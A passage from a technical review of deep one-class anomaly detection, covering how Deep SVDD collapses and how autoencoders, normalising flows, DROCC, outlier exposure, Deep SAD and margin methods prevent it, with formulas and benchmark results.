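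With γ = 0, the method is an ordinary autoencoder. It has learned to copy loudness, so it copies the loud fan perfectly and gives it a score of zero. With γ = 1,000, the encoder weight is 0.003 and the representations have practically collapsed. The decoder returns nearly the same recording every time, so the score is close to the squared distance from the average healthy recording. This still works for two well-chosen measurements, but for photographs it amounts to comparing raw pixels with an average picture. When Hojjati and Armanfard set γ to 1,000 with ships from CIFAR-10 as the normal class, the AUC fell significantly.

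The balance can also change during training, because v is trainable. As v grows, the factor γ/(v² + γ) shrinks towards zero for any fixed γ. The encoder makes its outputs smaller, the decoder magnifies them again, and the sphere's term disappears although the representation has lost no information. The loud fan still scores 25 times as much as a healthy one, but the absolute difference is small, and in a real network it can be lost among unrelated reconstruction errors. Weight decay limits this rescaling, but Hojjati and Armanfard set its constant to only 10⁻⁷. In their runs, the total loss was almost equal to the reconstruction error after the first few iterations. They attribute this to the falling learning rate for the centre, but rescaling would have the same effect.

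Besides preventing collapse, a decoder lets users see which measurements were reconstructed poorly. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2026), in *Physics-Informed Anomaly Detection and Fault Localization for Wind Turbines Using Multi-Strategy DASVDD*, use this to trace faults in wind turbines from 24 readings a minute. They also penalise reconstructions that violate known physical relations, such as the fixed ratio between generator and rotor speed. In their tests, weighting any of these penalties too heavily worsened the reconstruction, so each penalty's weight needs tuning.

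### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder adds noise between the encoder and the decoder. For each coordinate of the representation, the encoder outputs a mean m and a standard deviation t, and the decoder receives a random draw from the Gaussian they describe. The loss adds to the reconstruction error a penalty for differing from a standard Gaussian, which is, for each coordinate,

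½(m² + t² − 1 − ln t²).

This discourages the rescaling described above. If the encoder shrinks all the means to within 0.01 of each other but keeps t near 1, the noise is much larger than the differences between the means, and the decoder cannot rebuild the input. If the encoder also shrinks t to 0.01, the penalty rises to 4.1 per coordinate, and it grows without limit as t approaches zero.

Several methods combine such a network with Deep SVDD. *Variational autoencoder driven adversarial SVDD for power battery* attributes collapse to deterministic outputs and uses the variational autoencoder to prevent it, testing the idea on 5 million data points from car batteries. But noise alone does not prevent collapse. If the encoder outputs m = 0 and t = 1 for every input, the penalty is zero and the representation contains no information. As in DASVDD, only the reconstruction error penalizes this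 solution, so the weight on that error still matters.

### Invertible networks and volume

An invertible network needs no decoder, because one can compute its input exactly from its output. The usual building block is a coupling layer, which splits its input into two parts, b and a. An additive coupling layer leaves b unchanged and replaces a with a + f(b), where f is any neural network, with or without biases. For example, if f(b) = b², the input (b, a) = (2, 5) becomes (2, 9). Since b is unchanged, one can compute f(2) = 4 again and subtract it from 9 to recover 5. The next layer mixes or swaps the parts, so every number eventually changes.

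If the input can be recovered exactly from the output, two different inputs can never have the same output. This makes exact collapse impossible, but almost complete collapse can still happen. For example, multiplying every input by 0.000001 is invertible, yet it brings all outputs close to a centre at zero and so lowers a loss that measures only distance from that centre.

A penalty for shrinking is still missing, and the Jacobian determinant can measure the shrinking. For a map φ, the absolute value of the determinant at x, written |det J(x)|, is the factor by which φ multiplies small volumes near x. Doubling one coordinate and halving another gives a determinant of 1, because the area stays the same. Multiplying each of 100 coordinates by 0.9 gives 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. An additive coupling layer has a determinant of 1 everywhere, because it only shifts a by an amount that depends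 on b.

Affine coupling layers also multiply a by a factor that depends on b, so their determinant varies from input to input. A network whose determinant is the same for all inputs is called a uniformly scaling flow. It can bend and shear the data, but it changes the volume of every region by the same factor.

### Maximum likelihood as a Deep SVDD loss

A normalising flow combines an invertible network φ with a simple base distribution for its outputs, usually a Gaussian. The model's density p̂(x) is the base density at φ(x) times |det J(x)|. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the weights to make the training examples as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −ln p̂(x).

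Abu Zaid, Katzke, Müller and Neider show in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* that this training can coincide with Deep SVDD. They take a Gaussian base with centre c and a variance of ½ in every direction. In d dimensions its density at z is π^(−d/2)·exp(−‖z − c‖²), so

−ln p̂(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖² − ln|det J(x)| + (d/2) ln π.

In a uniformly scaling flow, |det J(x)| is a single number D that depends on the weights and not on x. The average over the training examples is therefore

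(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − ln D + constant.

This is the one-class Deep SVDD loss, with −ln D in place of weight decay. The variance is ½ only to avoid the factor of ½ that a standard Gaussian would put on the distance term.

The effect of the new term is easiest to see in one dimension. Let the data have mean zero and variance σ², let the centre be zero, and let the flow multiply each input by s. Then D = |s| and the loss is

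s²σ² − ln|s|.

For positive s, the slope of the loss is 2sσ² − 1/s, which is zero when s² = 1/(2σ²). The outputs then have variance ½, the same as the base distribution. For σ² = 4, the loss takes these values.

| s | Deep SVDD term | −ln s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.354 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 2.30 | 2.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

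The Deep SVDD term alone is smallest at s = 0, where the output is constant. Adding the determinant term makes the loss infinite for a constant output. The variance penalty in VICReg makes that loss only finite, and other solutions may have a higher one. If a flow scales several independent measurements separately, D is the product of the scales, so scaling any one measurement to zero also makes the loss infinite. The determinant term therefore rules out dimensional collapse as well, and it has no weight for the designer to choose.

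### Density inversion

A detector can avoid collapse and still rank inputs the wrong way round. Abu Zaid and colleagues call this density inversion when Deep SVDD maps less probable inputs closer to the centre than more probable ones. (The same phrase also describes density models that give foreign images high density.)

Their example uses normal data from a standard Gaussian in more than two dimensions and a map that sends a point at distance r from the centre to distance 1/(αr), for some number α > 0. The average Deep SVDD loss, leaving out weight decay, is

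1/(α²(d − 2)),

which one can make as small as desired by raising α. With d = 100 and α = 1, it is about 0.01. Normal points lie close to distance 10 and score about 0.01, while a point at distance 20, which is far less probable, scores only 0.0025. If the anomalies all lie well outside the normal shell, the AUC is close to 0%, which is worse than the 50% of a collapsed network.

If the map keeps each point's direction, applying it twice returns the original point, so it is invertible everywhere except at the centre and a decoder could undo it. Keeping the input recoverable therefore does not guarantee a sensible ranking. The map achieves its low loss by squeezing the outer region into a small ball and spreading out the region near the centre, so its volume factor varies enormously.

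A uniformly scaling flow has the same Jacobian determinant at every input, so its density at x is a fixed constant times exp(−‖φ(x) − c‖²). An input therefore lies farther from the centre exactly when its density is lower. In an ordinary flow, the determinant varies between inputs and can reverse this order, so ranking inputs by density requires computing the full density.

Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this on artificial data from two overlapping Gaussian groups, one round and one stretched, in 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions. Only the uniformly scaling flow produced distances from the centre that fell steadily as the true density rose in all four cases. With the ordinary flow, this relation broke down at 128 dimensions. Deep SVDD's distances looked nearly unrelated to density in low dimensions and formed separate clusters in high ones.

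The guarantee applies to the density the flow has learned, which can differ from the true one. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, prove that flows with a constant determinant cannot approximate every distribution, however large the network. If we ignore the requirement that the flow be continuous, the best such flow sorts regions by density and places the densest nearest the centre. Its density values can be wrong, but they are in the right order, which is enough for a detector that only ranks inputs.

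Real networks are continuous, however, and Draxler and colleagues prove that the model's density then has exactly as many peaks as the base distribution. A Gaussian base has only one peak, so when they trained such a flow on data in two separate groups, it left a thin bridge of high density between the groups. If a fan has two normal speeds, a recording of it stuck between them might fall on the bridge and pass as normal. They suggest using a base distribution with several peaks instead.

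### Minimising the volume directly

Before this proof, Sendera, Śmieja and colleagues (2021) had already combined SVDD with flows in *Flow-based SVDD for anomaly detection*. They train a flow made of additive coupling layers with the soft-boundary SVDD objective, which they apply after dividing the flow's outputs by D^(1/d), where D is the flow's determinant and d is the number of dimensions. This makes the overall determinant 1. For instance, if a flow in two dimensions shrinks areas by a factor of 100, D is 0.01 and they divide by 0.1. A sphere around the outputs then has the same volume as the region of inputs that map into it, so shrinking the outputs no longer shrinks the sphere.

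On Thyroid, a dataset of medical records, the method of Sendera and colleagues had an AUC of 98.0%, against 74.9% for Deep SVDD. The gap looks much smaller in F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. Sendera and colleagues report an F1 of 71.0% for their method, and *OneFlow* (Maziarka, Śmieja and colleagues, 2020), a related paper by many of the same researchers, reports 69.9% for Deep SVDD on the same data. The two measures need not agree, but part of the AUC gap may come from differences in how well each team trained Deep SVDD.

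*OneFlow* minimises the volume of the accepted region itself. For a flow with determinant D, the logarithm of that volume is

ln V + d ln R − ln D,

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and R is the radius that holds 95% of the training batch. The determinant term appears again. If the network multiplies all its outputs by s, then d ln R and ln D both change by d ln s and the loss stays the same, so the network gains nothing by shrinking.

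The *OneFlow* loss depends only on examples near the boundary, about 8% of a batch of 256, whereas likelihood training uses every example. In one experiment, 98% of the data formed one group and 2% another. *OneFlow* left the whole small group outside its region, while a flow trained by maximum likelihood accepted part of it. Excluding the small group is useful if it consists of undetected faults, and harmful if it comes from a rare but healthy fan speed.

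Flows with a constant determinant do not consistently perform better. On images, Maziarka and colleagues compared three kinds of flow using their volume loss. The additive flow, whose determinant is constant, reached a mean AUC of 96.4% on MNIST, against 68.3% for Real-NVP and 89.5% for Glow, whose determinants vary. But the volume for those two was only estimated from random points, which may have hurt training. On KDDCUP, a set of network-intrusion records, flows trained by maximum likelihood had an F1 of 66.5% with a constant determinant and 92.7% with a variable one. *OneFlow* reached 97.0% with a constant determinant, so the choice of loss mattered more on this dataset than the choice of flow.

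### Tests on industrial images

Abu Zaid and colleagues tested uniformly scaling flows inside three existing detectors for industrial images, CFlow, FastFlow and U-Flow. Each runs a flow on features from a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet. The team replaced the affine coupling layers with additive ones and added linear layers with a fixed determinant to restore some flexibility. They kept the original papers' settings and did not tune for each category, so their scores are lower than the published ones.

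The table gives mean AUCs over the categories of MVTec AD and VisA, a second industrial collection with twelve categories, including circuit boards, candles and cashews. The number after ± is the standard deviation across three runs, averaged over categories. "Image" is the AUC for flagging whole pictures, and "pixel" is the AUC for marking defective pixels.

| Test | Detector | Original flow | Uniformly scaling flow |
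|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, image | CFlow | 72.5 ± 12.8 | 90.8 ± 1.1 |
| | FastFlow | 91.3 ± 1.5 | 91.0 ± 0.9 |
| | U-Flow | 92.7 ± 4.6 | 94.5 ± 0.6 |
| MVTec AD, pixel | CFlow | 95.4 ± 1.0 | 96.6 ± 0.0 |
| | FastFlow | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 96.8 ± 0.2 |
| | U-Flow | 95.9 ± 2.8 | 97.0 ± 0.4 |
| VisA, image | CFlow | 82.5 ± 8.3 | 88.4 ± 0.9 |
| | FastFlow | 88.0 ± 1.7 | 87.7 ± 0.6 |
| | U-Flow | 84.6 ± 6.7 | 85.6 ± 0.6 |
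| VisA, pixel | CFlow | 97.8 ± 0.5 | 98.2 ± 0.0 |
| | FastFlow | 96.3 ± 0.7 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| | U-Flow | 95.8 ± 3.8 | 95.7 ± 1.8 |

The main benefit is stability, since the variation between runs fell in all twelve comparisons, while the mean rose clearly in some and stayed about the same in others. CFlow gained 18 points on MVTec AD mostly because the original version's results varied so much between runs. On metal nuts, the original averaged 32.6% with a standard deviation of 42.6 points, and the new version reached 99.3%.

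Scores fell sharply in some categories, with FastFlow dropping from 91.8% to 71.0% on cables and CFlow from 97.7% to 72.1% on grids. A further test on MVTec AD separated the effects of the two changes. Additive coupling alone gave CFlow and U-Flow about the same gains as the full replacement. It lowered FastFlow's image-level score by 7 points, but the extra linear layers recovered nearly all of that loss.

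These experiments measure the effect of making the determinant constant. They provide little evidence about collapse, because the original detectors are also flows, trained by maximum likelihood, and so did not have the constant solution of Deep SVDD.

### What invertibility costs

An invertible network must have as many outputs as inputs. Deep SVDD compressed a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 128, but a flow must keep all 3,072, including those that describe the background. The irrelevant numbers dilute the score, as they did for the density detector that had to use all 100 measurements.

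The soap-bubble objection also applies to a well-trained flow. With a variance of ½ in each of 3,072 directions, normal outputs lie about 39 units from the centre, yet an output at the centre would still get the best possible score.

To allow compression, Abu Zaid and colleagues put a uniformly scaling flow behind the encoder of a variational autoencoder, and score each input by its density in the compressed space and its reconstruction error. On MVTec AD, this hybrid was more accurate and more stable than a version with a variable determinant, but it did not match the specialised flow detectors. The link between distance and density holds only in the compressed space. If the encoder maps an anomaly to the same place as a normal input, only the reconstruction error can reveal the anomaly.

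The determinant can also grow without limit. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a pixel has the same value in every training image, so that σ² = 0. The loss is then −ln|s|, which the flow can keep lowering by stretching that direction. The slightest change in the pixel then produces an enormous score. Abu Zaid and colleagues counter this with a prior on the determinant that penalises values far from 1. When the determinant varies with the input, the problem can occur in one region at a time. Some of their training runs with such flows failed for this reason, but none did with uniformly scaling flows.

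Flows sometimes assign high density to images unlike their training data, as Glow did to house numbers. Neither a constant determinant nor a prior on it addresses this, because the ranking still follows density in pixel coordinates. In a milder test, Maziarka and colleagues trained two constant-determinant flows on Fashion-MNIST, aiming to leave 5% of the training images outside the boundary, and tested them on handwritten digits. *OneFlow* flagged 92.5% of the digits and the likelihood-trained flow 89.6%. With digits as the normal data and clothing as the anomalies, both were almost perfect.

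*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* notes that flows trained on pixels tend to learn generic low-level regularities, and that flows trained on the features of a deep network detect anomalies much better. CFlow, FastFlow and U-Flow all use features from a pretrained network. The flow then preserves the features but not the image, so it cannot detect an anomaly that the pretrained network does not distinguish from normal inputs.

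## Training against artificial or borrowed anomalies

Deep SVDD has a constant solution because its loss depends only on normal examples. If the loss also covers inputs that the network has to reject, a constant output is wrong for some inputs. Suppose the network is trained to separate normal inputs from an equal number of stand-ins for anomalies. With the usual log loss, a constant output has an average loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, as it did with random labels. But these labels are not random, so a network that learns to separate the two groups can reach a loss near zero.

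The designer then has to choose the stand-ins for anomalies. The reduction of Steinwart and colleagues allows uniform noise, but in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff and colleagues point out that high-dimensional inputs require a massive number of noise points. Uniform noise also looks nothing like the anomalies a detector has to reject, such as dogs when it was trained on cats. Later methods therefore use pseudo-anomalies that lie closer to the normal data, or a few real anomalies.

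### Hard negatives around the normal data

*DROCC* (Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) generates pseudo-anomalies from the normal examples. It assumes that normal data lie on a low-dimensional surface in the input space, that this surface is nearly flat at small scales, and that the training examples cover it well. For instance, recordings of healthy fans that vary in loudness but not in pitch lie on a line in the plane of loudness and pitch. Under these assumptions, most points farther than a small distance r from every training example are anomalous.

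For each training example xᵢ, let Nᵢ(r) be the set of points between r and γr away from xᵢ and at least r from every other training example. The network f has a single output, high for normal inputs, and the loss is

λ‖θ‖² + Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), +1) + μ · max ℓ(f(x̃), −1) ],

where the maximum runs over all points x̃ in Nᵢ(r). Here θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ is the log loss, the labels +1 and −1 mean normal and anomalous, and μ is the weight on the pseudo-anomalies. The maximum picks a hard negative, the point in the set that the network most confidently mistakes for normal. Training has four steps.

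1. For a number of batches, train the network to label the normal examples +1.
2. For each example x in a new batch, draw a random offset h.
3. Move h several steps in the direction that most raises the loss for labelling x + h as anomalous. After each step, rescale h so that its length lies between r and γr.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on x and x + h, and return to step 2 with the next batch.

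With μ = 1, a constant output has a loss of at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39, per training example, so it is no longer the best solution if the network can separate the two groups. If the radius r were zero, the pseudo-anomalies would be copies of the normal examples, and a constant output would be optimal again.

Step 3 checks only the distance from x, because comparing each candidate with the whole training set would be slow, so some pseudo-anomalies can be normal. In the fan example with r = 0.5, the point with loudness 0.5 and pitch 1 is 0.5 away from the recording (0, 1) but is also a healthy recording. Goyal and colleagues report that their search does not find such points in practice. High dimensions help, because if the normal surface has 30 dimensions in a space of 3,072, only about 1% of the squared length of a random offset lies along the surface.

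The table gives mean AUCs on CIFAR-10 under the one-vs-rest protocol.

| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training image | 59.5% |
| Deep SVDD | 64.8% |
| DROCC with random points instead of the search | 69.3% |
| DROCC | 74.2% |

The search adds about five points on average. It raises the AUC for deer from 56.1% to 73.6% but makes almost no difference for cats, frogs and ships. DROCC also beat Deep SVDD on ten classes of larger ImageNet photographs, with a mean of 72.8% against 63.3%. On recordings of spoken keywords, its lead was small, at 70.2% against 68.4%.

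DROCC needs no anomalies to train, but its radius is hard to choose without them. Goyal and colleagues suggest a value near √d/2 for inputs with d normalised coordinates, which is about 28 for CIFAR-10. They used radii from 8 for aeroplanes and cars to 40 for birds. Too large a radius leaves the boundary loose, and too small a radius makes the network overfit or fail to converge. Held-out normal examples reveal false alarms but not missed anomalies, so they cannot identify the best radius.

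DROCC's assumption is easiest to check on artificial data. Goyal and colleagues placed normal points on a sine wave and anomalies on a copy of the wave shifted vertically by 0.2. DROCC reached an AUC of 96.8% and Deep SVDD 65.9%, while the distance to the nearest training point separated the two groups perfectly. On CIFAR-10 cars, the same nearest-neighbour score reached only 44.2%, which suggests that 5,000 pictures do not cover the surface of car photographs as well as the training points covered the sine wave. DROCC's gain on photographs therefore probably comes more from the features the network learns than from the assumption being literally true. When the sine-wave data had eight extra coordinates of pure noise, DROCC learned an inaccurate boundary, because its distance counts every direction equally.

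### Recognising transformations

In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) train an ordinary classifier using only normal images. They make 72 versions of each image by flipping it or not and applying one of nine shifts and one of four rotations. The classifier learns to recognise which of the 72 transformations produced each version. A constant output has an average loss of at least log 72, or about 4.28, so to do better the network has to learn what normal images look like when upright and centred.

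To score a new image, the method applies all 72 transformations and runs the classifier on each result. The simplest score is the average probability the classifier gives to the correct transformation, and a low average marks the image as an anomaly. The full version fits a probability distribution to the classifier's outputs on normal images, which improved the results only slightly.

The method's mean AUC on CIFAR-10 was 86.0%, against 64.8% for Deep SVDD. It did best on cars (95.7%) and horses (95.5%), which usually appear with their wheels or legs at the bottom, so a network can find the orientation from features that other objects lack. It reached 74.7% on aeroplanes, which are photographed from many angles. Among the broader groups of CIFAR-100, it scored only 58.0% on invertebrates other than insects.

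Golan and El-Yaniv isolated the role of orientation by training a classifier to distinguish images of one digit from their mirror images.

| Normal digit | Anomaly | Transformation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | Mirror flip | 64.6% |
| 3 | 8 | Mirror flip | 95.7% |
| 8 | 3 | Shift by 7 pixels | 91.9% |

If every 8 were perfectly symmetrical, the flipped and unflipped images would be identical. The network's best output would be a probability of one half for each, whatever the input, which is the constant solution again. Handwritten 8s are only roughly symmetrical, so the network learns something, but not enough.

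Normal data with varied orientations cause the same problem. When Goyal and colleagues added mirror flips and rotations of up to 30 degrees to the normal CIFAR-10 images, the mean AUC of the transformation method fell from 86.0% to 69.1%, whereas DROCC's fell only from 74.2% to 71.6%. Screws lying at random angles on a conveyor belt would be a similar case.

An anomaly that leaves the orientation intact, such as a line drawn across an upright car, is also hard to detect. This may be why both regularised versions of Deep SVDD that Chong and colleagues tested beat the transformation method on images with added brush strokes, which have no apparent geometrical structure. The transformation method needs no anomalies for training, but choosing the transformations involves an assumption about how anomalies differ from normal data. Golan and El-Yaniv also tried blurring, sharpening and changes of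 brightness, which made detection worse.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive methods also train on altered copies, but the network does not have to name the alteration. The designer makes two copies of each picture with mild changes such as cropping and recolouring. The network learns to give the two copies similar representations and to give other pictures different ones. For a copy with representation z and its partner z′, the usual loss is

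−log [ exp(s(z, z′)/t) / Σₖ exp(s(z, zₖ)/t) ],

where s is the cosine of the angle between two representations, t is a constant, and the sum covers the partner and the other pictures in the batch. Suppose there are nine other pictures and t = 0.1. A constant output makes all ten similarities equal, so the loss is log 10, or 2.30. If the partner has similarity 1 and the others 0, the loss is 0.0004.

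This loss treats each normal picture as a negative for the others, so it spreads normal data out, whereas Deep SVDD pulls it together. Detectors that use this loss usually score an input by its similarity to the closest training examples instead of its distance from one centre.

CSI (Tack et al., 2020) also pushes the representations of rotated copies away from that of the original image, so a car on its side acts as a pseudo-anomaly for upright cars. This helps with objects of fixed orientation, for the same reason as transformation classification, but it suits textures such as gravel poorly because a rotated patch of gravel is still normal.

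### Outlier exposure

The internet supplies endless pictures that are almost certainly not normal for a given task. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train detectors on such borrowed data and find that they then detect kinds of anomaly absent from training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the general form of the objective:

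average of L on normal data + λ · average of L_OE on borrowed data,

where L is the detector's original loss and L_OE is a loss for failing to treat the borrowed data as foreign. For a classifier with several normal classes, L_OE is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability on a borrowed input. Hendrycks and colleagues also used the approach to reduce density inversion in generative models trained on CIFAR-10.

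In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff and colleagues tested two simple ways of using borrowed images. One is a plain classifier that separates normal from borrowed images. The other, the hypersphere classifier, keeps the closed boundary of Deep SVDD. It gives an input the probability exp(−‖φ(x)‖²) of being normal, so the log loss is

‖φ(x)‖² for a normal image, and −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)) for a borrowed one.

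Without borrowed images, this is Deep SVDD with its centre at the origin. With them, mapping everything to the centre makes the loss infinite.

The borrowed images for CIFAR-10 came from a collection of 80 million small web pictures, with all CIFAR images removed. For thirty classes of ImageNet photographs, they came from a larger version of ImageNet, with the standard version's thousand classes removed. The test anomalies therefore belonged to classes absent from training. The table gives mean AUCs.

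| Method | Borrowed images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | No | 64.8% | |
| Improved transformation method | No | 90.1% | |
| Improved transformation method | Yes | 95.6% | 85.7% |
| Hypersphere classifier | Yes | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Plain classifier | Yes | 96.1% | 97.7% |

Classifiers needed very few borrowed images to perform well. On ImageNet, a classifier trained with 64 random borrowed images beat the previous best result of 85.7%, from a method that used tens of thousands. On CIFAR-10, 128 borrowed images made a classifier competitive with the best methods that used none. Each training batch held 128 normal and 128 borrowed images, so the few borrowed images were repeated often, varied by random crops, flips and colour changes. The hypersphere classifier did better with the smallest sets of borrowed images, and the plain classifier did better with larger ones.

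Even a single borrowed class worked well on CIFAR-10. A network trained to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting other things that are not cars, though the test contained no beavers. Ruff and colleagues suggest that one photograph holds many informative examples at different scales, from fine texture to overall layout. Their blurring experiment supports this: removing fine detail from the borrowed images made the AUC drop quickly, even when the blur was slight. On handwritten digits, with letters as the borrowed data, the hypersphere classifier always beat the plain classifier. Digits have little structure at different scales, so a closed boundary matters more there.

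Outlier exposure is not strictly one-class, because the user has to know that the borrowed data are not normal. Blanchard and colleagues showed that a classifier trained to separate normal data from a mixture that includes some normal data still learns the right ranking. In principle, then, a few normal examples in the borrowed data do little harm.

However, the benchmark favours the method because its test anomalies, like the borrowed images, are ordinary photographs of objects, though the classes differ. A network would learn much less from random photographs about how a scratched screw differs from an intact one. Ruff and colleagues recommend moving to harder benchmarks such as MVTec AD.

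### A few labelled anomalies

Sometimes an engineer does have recordings of a few real faults. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extend Deep SVDD to use them. Their method, Deep SAD, takes n unlabelled examples, mostly normal, and m labelled ones, and minimises

(1/(n + m)) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (η/(n + m)) Σⱼ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ) − c‖²)^(ỹⱼ),

plus weight decay. The label ỹⱼ is +1 for a known normal example and −1 for a known anomaly, and η sets the weight of the labelled data. For an anomaly, the exponent −1 turns the squared distance into its inverse. An anomaly 0.1 from the centre adds 100 to the sum, and one at distance 10 adds 0.01.

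Ruff and colleagues tried subtracting the squared distance instead, but that loss has no lower limit and training diverged. A hinge loss, which stops rewarding distance beyond a fixed margin, was hard to optimise. The inverse of the squared distance is smooth and never falls below zero.

They also interpret the loss in terms of entropy. For outputs that follow a Gaussian with variance σ² in each of d directions, the entropy is (d/2)(1 + log 2πσ²), so it rises with the variance. The loss therefore lowers the entropy of normal data by pulling them inwards and raises the entropy of anomalies by pushing them outwards. It does not require anomalies to resemble one another.

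The protection against collapse depends on the number of labelled anomalies. If all the labelled examples are anomalies, η = 1, and a network places every input at the same squared distance D from the centre, the loss is (nD + m/D)/(n + m). Its minimum, at D = √(m/n), is 2√(nm)/(n + m). For 5,000 normal images, the lowest loss a constant output can reach is 0.198 with 50 anomalies, 0.028 with one and zero with none. Ruff and colleagues accordingly say that collapse is not a problem with enough labelled anomalies, but they still leave out the bias terms.

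In their main experiment, the labelled anomalies came from only one of the nine anomalous classes, but the test set included all nine. The table gives mean AUCs over 90 pairings of a normal class with a known anomalous class. The plain classifier treats every unlabelled example as normal.

| Labelled share of training data | Deep SAD, CIFAR-10 | Plain classifier, CIFAR-10 | Deep SAD, Fashion-MNIST | Plain classifier, Fashion-MNIST |
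|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.9% | | 89.2% | |
| 1% | 72.6% | 55.6% | 90.0% | 74.4% |
| 5% | 77.9% | 63.5% | 90.5% | 76.8% |
| 10% | 79.8% | 67.7% | 91.3% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 81.9% | 80.5% | 91.0% | 81.4% |

About 50 labelled images raised the AUC by nearly 12 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than one point on Fashion-MNIST, where the plain classifier did far worse than a detector trained without anomalies. With 5% labelled data and 10% contamination, increasing the number of known anomalous classes from one to five raised Deep SAD's AUC on CIFAR-10 from 71.8% to 80.4%.

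The weak classifier result here seems to contradict the strong one with borrowed images. The later experiments balanced each batch, altered the images at random, and usually borrowed images from many classes. Ruff and colleagues suggest that unbalanced batches may be one reason another team's classifier scored only 56.1% on ImageNet. Deep SAD reached 94.5% on CIFAR-10 with borrowed images in place of labelled anomalies.

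Deep SAD is still in use. *Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026), for example, builds on it to detect electrical arcs where a train's current collector meets the overhead wire.

### Margins and several spheres

Two methods from 2026 combine spheres with examples to reject. In *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, Yang and colleagues place an outer sphere around the sphere that holds normal data. Their loss contains

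R² − νρ²,

where R is the inner radius, R² + ρ² is the squared radius of the outer sphere, and ν is a constant. Normal examples outside the inner sphere and anomalies inside the outer one add penalties. The network learns the centre and both radii as part of its last layer.

Yang and colleagues argue that the method tolerates collapse because the decision threshold lies between the two spheres and stays above zero even if R = 0. But a positive threshold does not help if every input maps to the same point, since all scores are then equal. The margin term protects better against collapse. If every input maps to the centre, the loss without weight decay cannot fall below zero in the range of settings they allow, while a network that keeps normal data at the centre and puts the anomalies at squared distance ρ² has a loss of −νρ². However, pushing the anomalies farther out keeps lowering the loss,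 as with the subtracted distance that made Deep SAD diverge, and only weight decay, with a constant of 5 × 10⁻⁶, opposes this.

The experiments use 10% of all the abnormal training data as labelled anomalies, which the paper describes as a small set. On CIFAR-10 that is about 4,500 images, nearly as many as the 5,000 normal ones, and they come from the same nine classes as the test anomalies. The method's mean AUC was 83.4%, against 73.8% for DROCC and 64.8% for Deep SVDD, neither of which trains on anomalies. The only competitor described as using anomalies, a kernel method, reached 70.9%. The comparison omits Deep SAD and a plain classifier, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the margin and how much from the 4,500 real anomalies.

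*Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, by Yang and colleagues, fits a sphere to each normal class and treats the other normal classes as pseudo-anomalies, so it uses no real anomalies. With three normal classes from CIFAR-10, its mean AUC over five combinations was 89.2%, compared with 78.8% for DeepMAD, an earlier method that also contrasts normal classes with one another.

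This training does not rule out collapse. If the network maps every input to one point, and every sphere is centred there with radius zero, no example lies strictly inside or outside any sphere. Every term of the loss except weight decay is then zero, the lowest possible value. These terms can also be zero when the classes have separate centres. Training that starts from different centres will probably end that way, but the terms are no lower there than under collapse. The method also needs at least two labelled normal classes, so an engineer with only one type of healthy fan cannot use it.

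### When the stand-ins mislead

A classifier trained to separate normal data from stand-in anomalies with density q learns the likelihood ratio q(x)/p⁺(x), where p⁺ is the density of normal data. It is therefore the best possible detector if real anomalies follow q. Choosing a q more concentrated than the uniform distribution assumes that anomalies are more likely in some regions than in others.

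In the earlier example with a standard Gaussian, training against stand-ins around 3 produces a detector that flags only values above 1.645. This detector beats the level set if real anomalies cluster around 3. If they cluster around −3 instead, it misses practically all of them, while the level set misses 14.9%.

A network can make the same mistake in its features. Suppose again that the only known faults are worn bearings that whine. A network that outputs the centre for every recording without a whine, and a point far from the centre for every recording with one, has almost no loss under Deep SAD. It has in effect collapsed for every other fault, so it scores a fan with a loose blade as perfectly normal. Pseudo-anomalies therefore rule out an exactly constant output, but they do not guarantee that the network responds to anything besides the difference they illustrate.

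*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* reports an extreme case on arrhythmia, a collection of heart recordings. A plain classifier trained with two or three labelled anomalies had an AUC of 39.2%, worse than guessing. A one-class SVM trained on the same measurements without labels reached 84.5%, though Ruff and colleagues had tuned it on test data.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar effect with coloured digits, where red digits and the digit one were normal. A classifier trained against borrowed data reached an AUC of 98%, while one trained against the blue anomalies, a subset of the real ones, reached 75%. Unrelated but more varied examples were thus more useful than real anomalies.

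*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) finds that training on labelled anomalies close to normal data improves detection of similar anomalies but can make detection of different ones much worse. Such examples force large changes in the scores near the normal region, which affect other anomalies unevenly.

Combining labelled anomalies with generated ones reduces the risk. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors with zeros as the normal digit and ones as known anomalies, then tested them on anomalies that also included zeros with half their pixels erased. They set each threshold so that 3% of anomalies passed as normal. A plain classifier then accepted 54% of the genuine zeros, and Deep SAD accepted 90.9%. DROCC accepted 98.2% when the labelled images of ones were added to its loss. A version that also used those images to learn which pixels matter for distance accepted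 99.4%.

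## Using features learned on other data

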